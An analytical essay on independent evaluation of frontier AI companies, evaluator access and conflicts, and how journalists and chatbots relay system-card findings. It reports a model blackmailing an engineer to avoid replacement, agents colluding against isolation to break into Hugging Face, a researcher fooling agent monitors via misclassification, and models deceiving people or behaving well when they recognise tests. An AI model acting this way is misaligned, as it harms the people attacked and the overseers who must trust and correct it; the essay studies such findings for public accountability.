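METR first reviewed one of these reports in 2025. In that report, Anthropic argued that two of its models were very unlikely to commit sabotage, meaning to act on their own in ways that help cause a later catastrophe. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, a critique by its internal reviewers and sample test data, and let METR interview key employees. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic completed a checklist of the assumptions METR's assessment would rely on, but METR could not publish the answers.

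METR agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier draft of its review listed 23 problems with the report, and the final version listed 12, partly because Anthropic had made corrections. The corrections improved the report but also meant that the public saw fewer of METR's criticisms. In 2026 METR began to publish two versions of each review, one of the report as METR first received it and one that takes Anthropic's revisions into account.

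METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Opus 4.6 and took three weeks, from 11 February to 4 March. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and it asked more than two dozen questions. It again agreed with the conclusion, this time that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two major disagreements about the evidence. METR thought the model might have behaved well in some tests because it recognised them as tests. It also thought Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of what the model could do by itself.

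METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This record of public use is reasonable evidence about a model already on sale, but it isn't available to reviewers when a company is deciding whether to release a new model.

Anthropic's private answers eased some of METR's concerns and increased another. One answer reduced a significant concern about the model's training to a minor one. Another revealed that an experiment testing whether the model could secretly complete a suspicious side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

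In all three reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but disputed some of the support for it. A journalist could truthfully write that independent experts agreed with Anthropic without telling readers that the experts had found the evidence for one of the conclusions inadequate.

### Working inside the companies

Some evaluators have worked in a company's offices. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) define an embedded assessment as one giving independent evaluators access to internal systems, staff and documents much like that of employees. They count two so far, both involving METR.

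In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the software that monitors the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision). The researcher found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. One could make the software misclassify an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR described this flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's systems. Anthropic fixed another flaw within 24 hours of METR identifying it.

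The overall result was more reassuring than the flaws alone suggest. METR (2026) reported that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. An outsider could not have learned about the weaknesses or the reason for reassurance from a system card.

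The second assessment followed a real attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how a planned two-day visit grew into six days over three visits. The investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

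OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. The investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, and they had no direct access to data from the company's infrastructure. Their remit excluded a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans to prevent another attack.

OpenAI's outside investigators depended on the company's product as well as its permission, because they could not have read all the transcripts themselves. If each transcript contained a million words, one person reading 200 words a minute would need more than 50 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had lied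 to them.

It is hard to say whether METR's findings differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI wrote its own report, which METR did not see before publication and had no remit to check. METR has called for deeper investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether particular training had caused the misbehaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that such investigations could take weeks or months.

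The UK AI Security Institute runs its own tests of a model's behaviour, so its findings do not rest on the company's measurements, whereas much of a document review must. In the institute's hacking exercises, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment, a result that OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed but still published. But the institute tests models by agreement, so a company can refuse, and readers need to know what access the institute had before deciding how far to trust a good result.

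### What evaluators disclose about themselves

Evaluators have often left out information about their access, funding and conflicts of interest. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. It gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points on several topics, depending on how fully the report covered them. The average was 0.35 for evaluators' access and resources. It was 0.15 for what the paper calls integrity, which includes how a company chose its evaluators, who paid them and whether they had conflicts of interest.

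Seven of these reports came from outside evaluators: three from METR, three from the UK institute and one from Apollo Research. All seven scored zero for integrity. The institute's reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 gave minimal information about access, and its other report gave none. Leaving out payment details matters less for a government body, which taxpayers fund, than for a private one, but readers still need to know what a company let it see.

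Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, so a low score doesn't mean the testing was poor. METR has since become much more open. Its 2026 reviews have appendices that list the dates, the materials it received and Anthropic's rights over publication. Readers can judge how far METR depends on Anthropic largely because METR disclosed these details.

### Who can stop publication

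The companies' control over what METR publishes has varied from one project to the next.

| METR's work | Time | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 3 weeks | Could redact sensitive information and veto the whole review |
| Review of Anthropic's automated research section | 7 weeks | Could redact sensitive information and veto the whole review |
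| Study of four companies' internal AI agents | 4-week window | No approval needed |
| Investigation at OpenAI | 6 days on site | Could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms |

Anthropic did not use its veto. It made no redactions to one review, and in the other METR rephrased a single minor point to reveal less about the model's training. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so a missing review would have been noticeable. The published criticism is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic was not demanding praise. But an evaluator who knows about a veto may soften a draft before the company asks, and readers can't tell when that has happened. METR says it wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

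METR acknowledged a similar pressure at OpenAI, writing that it needs good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators after serious incidents. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI also limited the public report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to the company had more than a hundred. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from the exceptions it noted. The public has to take METR's word for that, since nobody else outside OpenAI can compare the two versions.

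METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the study of four companies, had better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information and let METR publish without their approval. But Charnock and colleagues note that the published version does not mark every place where supporting context is missing. The investigation a few months later did not have the freedom that OpenAI had accepted in this study.

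Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could correct factual errors and redact narrowly defined sensitive information, but the evaluator would have the final say over the text and would state whether any redaction affected the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also discuss exit clauses, which let a company stop publication after an assessment. These might persuade nervous companies to take part but would distort what the public sees. If evaluators examined ten companies and found serious faults at three, and those three withdrew, the public would read seven favourable reports. One version of the clause would still require disclosure of each assessment's purpose and dates, so readers would know that three reports were missing but not why.

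### Money and careers

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, in line with its usual policy. It accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models, which METR estimated were worth roughly $400,000. This is less worrying than a fee of the same size, because METR spent the credits on the investigation. Stock analysts and credit rating agencies have faced much more direct financial conflicts.

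The prospect of another invitation probably matters more. A stock analyst whom a company shuts out can still study its filings and check her view against the share price. An evaluator shut out by an AI company loses the internal records and staff interviews that made her work distinctive, though she can still test its public models. Most of these arrangements cover a single project, so the company can decline to invite her back without breaking any promise.

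Evaluators and companies also recruit from the same small group of people. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became the UK institute's chief scientist. Their experience helps them know what to ask, and former employees can be a company's harshest critics. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a company later has a reason to judge it leniently.

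Charnock and colleagues think that excluding everyone with past connections to AI companies would be impractical, because too few people have the skills. They suggest that evaluators disclose their connections, rotate between companies, and wait before joining a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors. Some senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A drawback of rotation is that each new evaluator would have to learn a company's systems from the beginning.

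### Why companies limit access

Companies have legitimate reasons to be cautious about giving outside evaluators access. If an evaluator works remotely, the company may have to send login details for powerful models over the internet, and anyone who stole them might copy a model or remove its safeguards. Working on site reduces this risk, but visitors may overhear conversations or notice valuable methods unrelated to their task. Assessments also take up the time of security staff, lawyers and engineers.

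Companies worry about lawsuits too. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, an American bank that hired a security consultant to investigate a data breach. A federal court later ordered the bank to hand over the consultant's report. An AI company that invites evaluators in may be creating evidence against itself, a risk its competitors can avoid by refusing.

METR's experience supports the case for some secrecy. It judged that none of the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report hid anything that would have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk, although it thought Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. Most of the redactions protected Anthropic's intellectual property.

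These reasons justify redacting particular passages, but not a general veto, which would let a company suppress a finding that contains no secrets. Dario Amodei seems to accept this distinction. His proposal would let a company redact information that is commercially or legally sensitive, risky for security or confidential to somebody else, but not a merely unfavourable finding. The worry about lawsuits is a better argument for requiring assessments of every large developer than for letting each one decide, because a voluntary system puts the most open companies at a disadvantage.

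### Pledges, laws and the duty to the public

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators permanently, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. If the companies keep these promises, evaluators will no longer have to negotiate a new visit after each incident, and a permanent team could check whether a company had fixed the faults the team had found.

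The evaluators would still legally owe the public very little. Their contracts would be with the companies, and they would be allowed but not obliged to publish. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and, if that fails, to a government body. Going to the government body would help people at risk more than going to the board, but those people would have no right to insist on either.

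A company and an evaluator could change this by contract. American law lets a contract give enforceable rights to people who did not sign it, if the parties intend that. The contract could require the evaluator to publish a plain account of its findings every three months, and let members of the public go to court if it does not. None of the pledges includes such a term, and the contract would have to state it explicitly because courts seldom infer that the parties meant to give the public at large such rights.

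Six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House on 29 September that also provides for external auditors. But the accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press described it as a way for the companies to "self-police". A company that ignored its auditor would break its promise to the government, but auditors would have no duty to warn the people at risk.

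Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year, starting in 2028, to audit their compliance with the law's rules, which include publishing a safety framework. The developer chooses the auditor, as banks selling mortgage securities chose their rating agencies. If it dislikes one auditor's findings, it could look for another, but it could not avoid audits altogether. Because the audit covers only compliance, a company with a weak framework might pass.

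An accountant hired by a company can still have duties to others. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court called the independent auditor of a public company a "public watchdog" who owes ultimate allegiance to creditors, shareholders and the investing public. Decades of securities law supported that description, for example by making auditors liable for false figures in a registration statement. Illinois could give AI auditors a similar role, but hiring them for a compliance audit doesn't by itself make them answerable to people who might catch an engineered disease.

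California legislators have proposed two ways of supervising AI auditors, neither of which became law in 2025. One of them, AB 1405, would create a state register of AI auditors and let anyone report an auditor's misconduct. It would not give the public a right to hear from the auditors.

SB 813, as its sponsor first proposed it, would have the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers' safety. These bodies would report to the attorney general and the legislature, so they would have a better claim to represent Californians than an evaluator invited by a company. But the early version also gave certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. Someone harmed by a certified developer's model could then have a weaker case because a body she had never heard of had approved the developer.

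## What reaches the public through journalists and AI assistants

An expert with full access to an AI company can still fail to inform the public, because few people read the expert's report or the company's own documents. Most people who hear about a system card learn of it from a news story, and a growing number ask a chatbot. Reporters who covered two of Anthropic's findings kept some of the important details from the company's documents and left out others.

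### The blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card that described a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Staff gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared its values.

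Anthropic qualified this result in several ways. It had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Extreme actions like blackmail were rare in the finished model and hard to provoke, though more common than in earlier models, and the model almost always acted openly. Anthropic did not think its concerns about the model's alignment amounted to a major new risk.

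The 84% blackmail rate comes from one contrived scenario, so blackmail could still be rare in practice. If one conversation in ten million resembled that scenario, the model would attempt blackmail about once in every 12 million conversations. Nobody knows the real frequency, and it could rise as companies give AI models access to their email, so the test was worth reporting. But the percentage means very little to a reader who doesn't know about the scenario.

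Several reporters explained that the situation was invented. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) called the emails fictional and said the model had tried less drastic measures first. IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* mentioned safety testing, but its opening described threats against "engineers who tried to deactivate it". A reader who stopped there could easily think the model had threatened real Anthropic employees.

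eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* accurately quoted the instruction about goals. Quartz wrote only that the testers had prompted the model "to consider its next steps", which makes the blackmail look more like the model's own idea. Quartz also quoted Anthropic's admission that every version it tested "can be made to act inappropriately" for self-preservation, but left out the start of the sentence, which limited this to extreme situations and to prompts that encourage strategic reasoning.

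Fortune (2025) gave a good short account, calling the test "fictional and highly contrived" and explaining that the model had been "denied ethical options". Notebookcheck reported that such behaviour remained rare in ordinary contexts.

The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the 84% figure without the scenario. The headline also quoted an independent finding that Claude engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model the testers had studied. It would have needed more room to present these results fairly. Apollo Research had tested an early version of Opus 4, saved partway through training. Anthropic blamed the deception finding largely on the model being too willing to follow harmful instructions, a fault it later reduced. But Apollo had advised against releasing the early version, and Anthropic had no results from the same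 tests on the finished model.

Headlines matter because many people read nothing else. In "Sharing without clicking on news in social media" (2024), S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links. They estimated that people had shared about three-quarters of the links without opening them.

The choice of subject also affected what the public learned. In the same article, Axios reported that Anthropic had placed a model at Level 3 of its four-level safety scale for the first time, largely because it might help somebody make nuclear or biological weapons. Anthropic added safeguards because of that risk, but the headline was about deception and blackmail, which are much easier to picture.

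Stories about Claude alone could also lead readers to think other companies' models were safer. A month later, Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers in a similar scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs.

### From "very low" to "low"

The second finding depended on the word "very" in Anthropic's rating of the alignment risk from its models. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in its card for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July 2026. It raised the rating to "low" in a risk report on 14 August and repeated the new rating on 1 September in the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards.

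The ratings in the two cards are roughly comparable. In both, Anthropic rated the combined risk from its models, so the increase from July to September does not mean that Mythos 5.1 is more dangerous than Opus 5. The July rating concerned "significantly harmful outcomes" and the September rating "catastrophic harm". The new wording can't explain the increase, because every catastrophe is presumably a significantly harmful outcome, and the later rating therefore covers fewer events.

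In the September card, Anthropic said it had become less certain after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but it still thought its arguments probably supported a lower rating for the models in the August report. The change was mainly in Anthropic's confidence, and it had not measured the models suddenly getting worse. People at risk still have reason to care when a company becomes less sure that its products are safe.

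A short rating can also hide an increase. In its April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Readers who saw only "very low" would have missed the increase. Someone who first saw the rating in September, when it was "low", might have been reassured without knowing that it had been "very low" in April. Anthropic's summaries gave no probability for either rating.

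Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covered the August change on the day the report came out, gave both ratings and correctly cited the cybersecurity incidents. By contrast, the investors in *Lazy Prices* often took months to react to changed wording in annual reports.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), published the same day, also gave both ratings and the reason. But it wrongly said the rating covered "smaller hazards" rather than catastrophic harms such as biological weapons. The rating was about catastrophe, and the first threat in Anthropic's report was misalignment in high-stakes settings. SiliconANGLE also dated Anthropic's disclosure of three break-ins to June, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the date as 30 July.

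SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* summarised SiliconANGLE's story and repeated both mistakes, so a reader who compared the two articles would not have noticed them.

Other outlets led with a different part of the report. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, focused on the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's screening for biological weapons. A Russian article, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), explained that a setting meant only for employees had switched off the filters and logging on platforms used by about 50,000 contractors. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clear malicious use.

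The filter failure was a reasonable and arguably more important story to lead with. But the Russian article mentioned the higher alignment rating immediately afterwards, as though Anthropic had raised it because of the filters. A Japanese article, ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, attributed the increase mainly to Mythos 5's behaviour in controlled tests, such as misleading people and shutting down a rival AI agent, and partly to cybersecurity results. Readers in three languages could therefore get three different explanations for the higher rating.

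A story doesn't always become less accurate as it passes from one outlet to another. Ziua News based its Romanian article *Scăpat de sub control* ("Out of control", 2026) on Axios' story. Despite this headline, the article explained that Anthropic's models had not necessarily become more dangerous, and that the change was mainly due to uncertainty and the incidents during testing.

METR published its expert assessment of the rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October, 67 days after the report. By then the news coverage had ended and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. Reporters covering that launch in September had little reason to revisit a rating that had changed more than five weeks earlier.

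### Where exaggeration begins

Journalists are not always the source of the exaggeration in their stories. "The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases" (Petroc Sumner and colleagues, BMJ, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 resulting news stories, looking for three kinds of exaggeration.

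| Exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the press release did | News stories that contained it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims that one thing caused another | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

News stories were much more likely to exaggerate when the press release did. The study can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration, because a scientist who exaggerated to the press office might also have exaggerated to reporters. But universities apparently had little to gain from exaggerating, since exaggerated press releases were not clearly more likely to get coverage. In a later randomised trial with British press offices, Rachel Adams and colleagues (2019) also found no evidence that more careful claims reduced coverage.

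An AI company's launch page serves much like a press release. A university wants its research to sound important, but an AI company may want a danger to sound minor, so reporters who copy its launch page are more likely to understate a risk than to exaggerate it.

Anthropic's card gave both the alarming blackmail figure and the conditions of the test, but some journalists reported the figure without the conditions. Anthropic could have made that harder by putting both in one sentence, such as "When the test left the model only blackmail or replacement, it chose blackmail in 84% of runs." A headline writer could still shorten the sentence, but anyone who quoted it in full would include the most important condition.

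### What people know about the risks

In a survey published in September 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, and 57% rated its risks to society as high. A common fear among that 57% was that AI would weaken people's skills and relationships.

These worries are reasonable, but they don't show whether people know what AI companies have reported. Someone may be very concerned about AI because of her job without knowing that OpenAI and Anthropic treat some of their models as able to help make biological weapons. Someone else may know this and be unconcerned because he trusts the safeguards.

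A British survey asked more directly about awareness, but of uses of AI rather than the dangers companies report. "How Do People Feel About AI?" (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 93% of people had heard of driverless cars, but only 18% knew that AI could help assess whether someone was eligible for welfare benefits. People can evidently know about one use of AI and be unaware of another that might matter more to them.

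A survey could test whether system cards reach the public by describing several findings, some real and some invented, and asking which ones an AI company had reported. The invented findings would help identify people who would believe anything bad about AI. The survey could also ask whether Anthropic's rating of its alignment risk had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Very few people would probably know, but this is only a guess.

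In "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people different headlines about AI in experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but did not make them less concerned about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation. A company therefore has little reason to withhold a warning about pathogens for fear of distracting the public from everyday harms. However, the experiments measured concern, and a headline can frighten people without teaching them what a model can do.

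### Chatbots as intermediaries

In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025, 7% of people surveyed, and 15% of those under 25, said they used a chatbot for news each week. People could also give a chatbot a whole system card and ask what they need to know.

An AI-written summary has already introduced an error into accounts of Anthropic's August report. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents with machine-written summaries. One of these, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), states that Anthropic would not release a model called Model 2 because of greater concern about misalignment and cybersecurity. But Anthropic had told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release. Anthropic did raise its risk rating and did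 decide not to release Model 2, but the summary wrongly presented the first as the cause of the second. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated, but a reader would still need to find Anthropic's explanation to notice the mistake.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published the largest test of chatbots and news in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. In 31%, the sources were missing, misleading or wrong, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

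The broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, so they had some stake in the result. They tested free versions from mid-2025, which the companies have since replaced. Their questions were about the news, which a chatbot has to search for, whereas a user who uploads a system card avoids much of the sourcing problem. The chatbot may still summarise the card badly.

For "Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research" (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten language models and checked whether their conclusions were broader than those of the original texts. For example, a model might write that a treatment helps patients when the study found only that it helped the patients in a trial. In a comparison with summaries written by people, the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely to generalise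 too broadly. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse.

PC Gamer's headline contains the same kind of mistake, because it turns the result of one scenario into a general statement about Claude. A chatbot summarising a system card could likewise leave out the conditions behind a result, even if every word it used came from the document. These models are now old, so the figures may not apply to current ones. One could easily check by asking several chatbots to summarise the Opus 4 card and counting how many mention that the model's only alternative to blackmail was being replaced.

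A chatbot that searches the web may also repeat errors from the news if the user doesn't supply the card. It might find the SiliconANGLE and SC Media articles and treat them as two independent sources for the claim that Anthropic's rating covered only smaller hazards, even though one copied the other.

A user may also ask an AI assistant about the company that made it. Someone who asks Claude whether Anthropic's models are safe relies on Anthropic for both the evidence and the explanation. Anthropic could train Claude to give reassuring answers, and most users would be unable to tell.

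Some evidence suggests that a company's model can criticise its maker. According to the Russian article, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to judge how honest the August report was. The model called the report mostly candid, but said that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. This is encouraging, but Anthropic chose the documents and the question, and decided whether to publish the answer. The review also can't show how Claude would respond to an ordinary user who hadn't seen those documents. A cautious user could ask another company's chatbot the same question and compare the answers.

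Chatbots have a big advantage over newspapers because they can answer follow-up questions. Someone puzzled by Astra's two biology scores could ask what a refusal-adjusted score is, then ask whether 90% is good news. A journalist has to guess what readers won't understand, and has room for only a few explanations. But people ask about dangers they have already heard of. Someone who doesn't know that AI might help make a pathogen is unlikely to upload a system card and ask about its biology section.

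### The case for a short warning

All of this suggests companies might do better to give the public a short warning than to hope that journalists and chatbots will summarise a long document well. There is some evidence from medicine that short documents can work. In a randomised trial published in 2009, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch gave some people a one-page table of the benefits and side effects of two heartburn drugs, and gave others the information that normally came with the drugs' advertisements. Of those who saw the table, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of the others.

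The people in the trial had a choice between two products, which people exposed to a catastrophic risk do not have. But the trial shows that readers can use evidence about risk if someone presents it clearly. A company could try something similar with a system card. For Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic might write:

> This model could help somebody with basic scientific training make a known chemical or biological weapon. We block such requests in the public version, but our filters can fail. We also think there is a low risk that our models will cause a catastrophe by acting against our wishes. In July we called that risk very low. We are less sure now because our models broke into real computer systems during tests.

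This takes less than half a minute to read. It leaves out nearly all of Anthropic's evidence, but it says what the model might help someone do, how worried the company is and what has changed. A reporter could print all of it, and a chatbot summarizing it would have few conditions to drop.

Anthropic already publishes simpler accounts of its models in its online Transparency Hub, where it says it has "distilled" its technical assessments into "accessible highlights". The summary table for Claude Opus 4.7 includes a plain description of the model, but its entry on capabilities only refers readers to Section 8 of the system card.

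The main danger of a short warning is that the company decides what goes in it. OpenAI left biology out of Astra's safety overview, and tobacco companies' first packet warnings told smokers very little. Experts would therefore still need the full card to check whether the warning was accurate. Comparing five sentences with the relevant parts of the card would take them much less time than reviewing all of it.

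Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 only three weeks apart, so each warning would have to start with what had changed to keep people reading.
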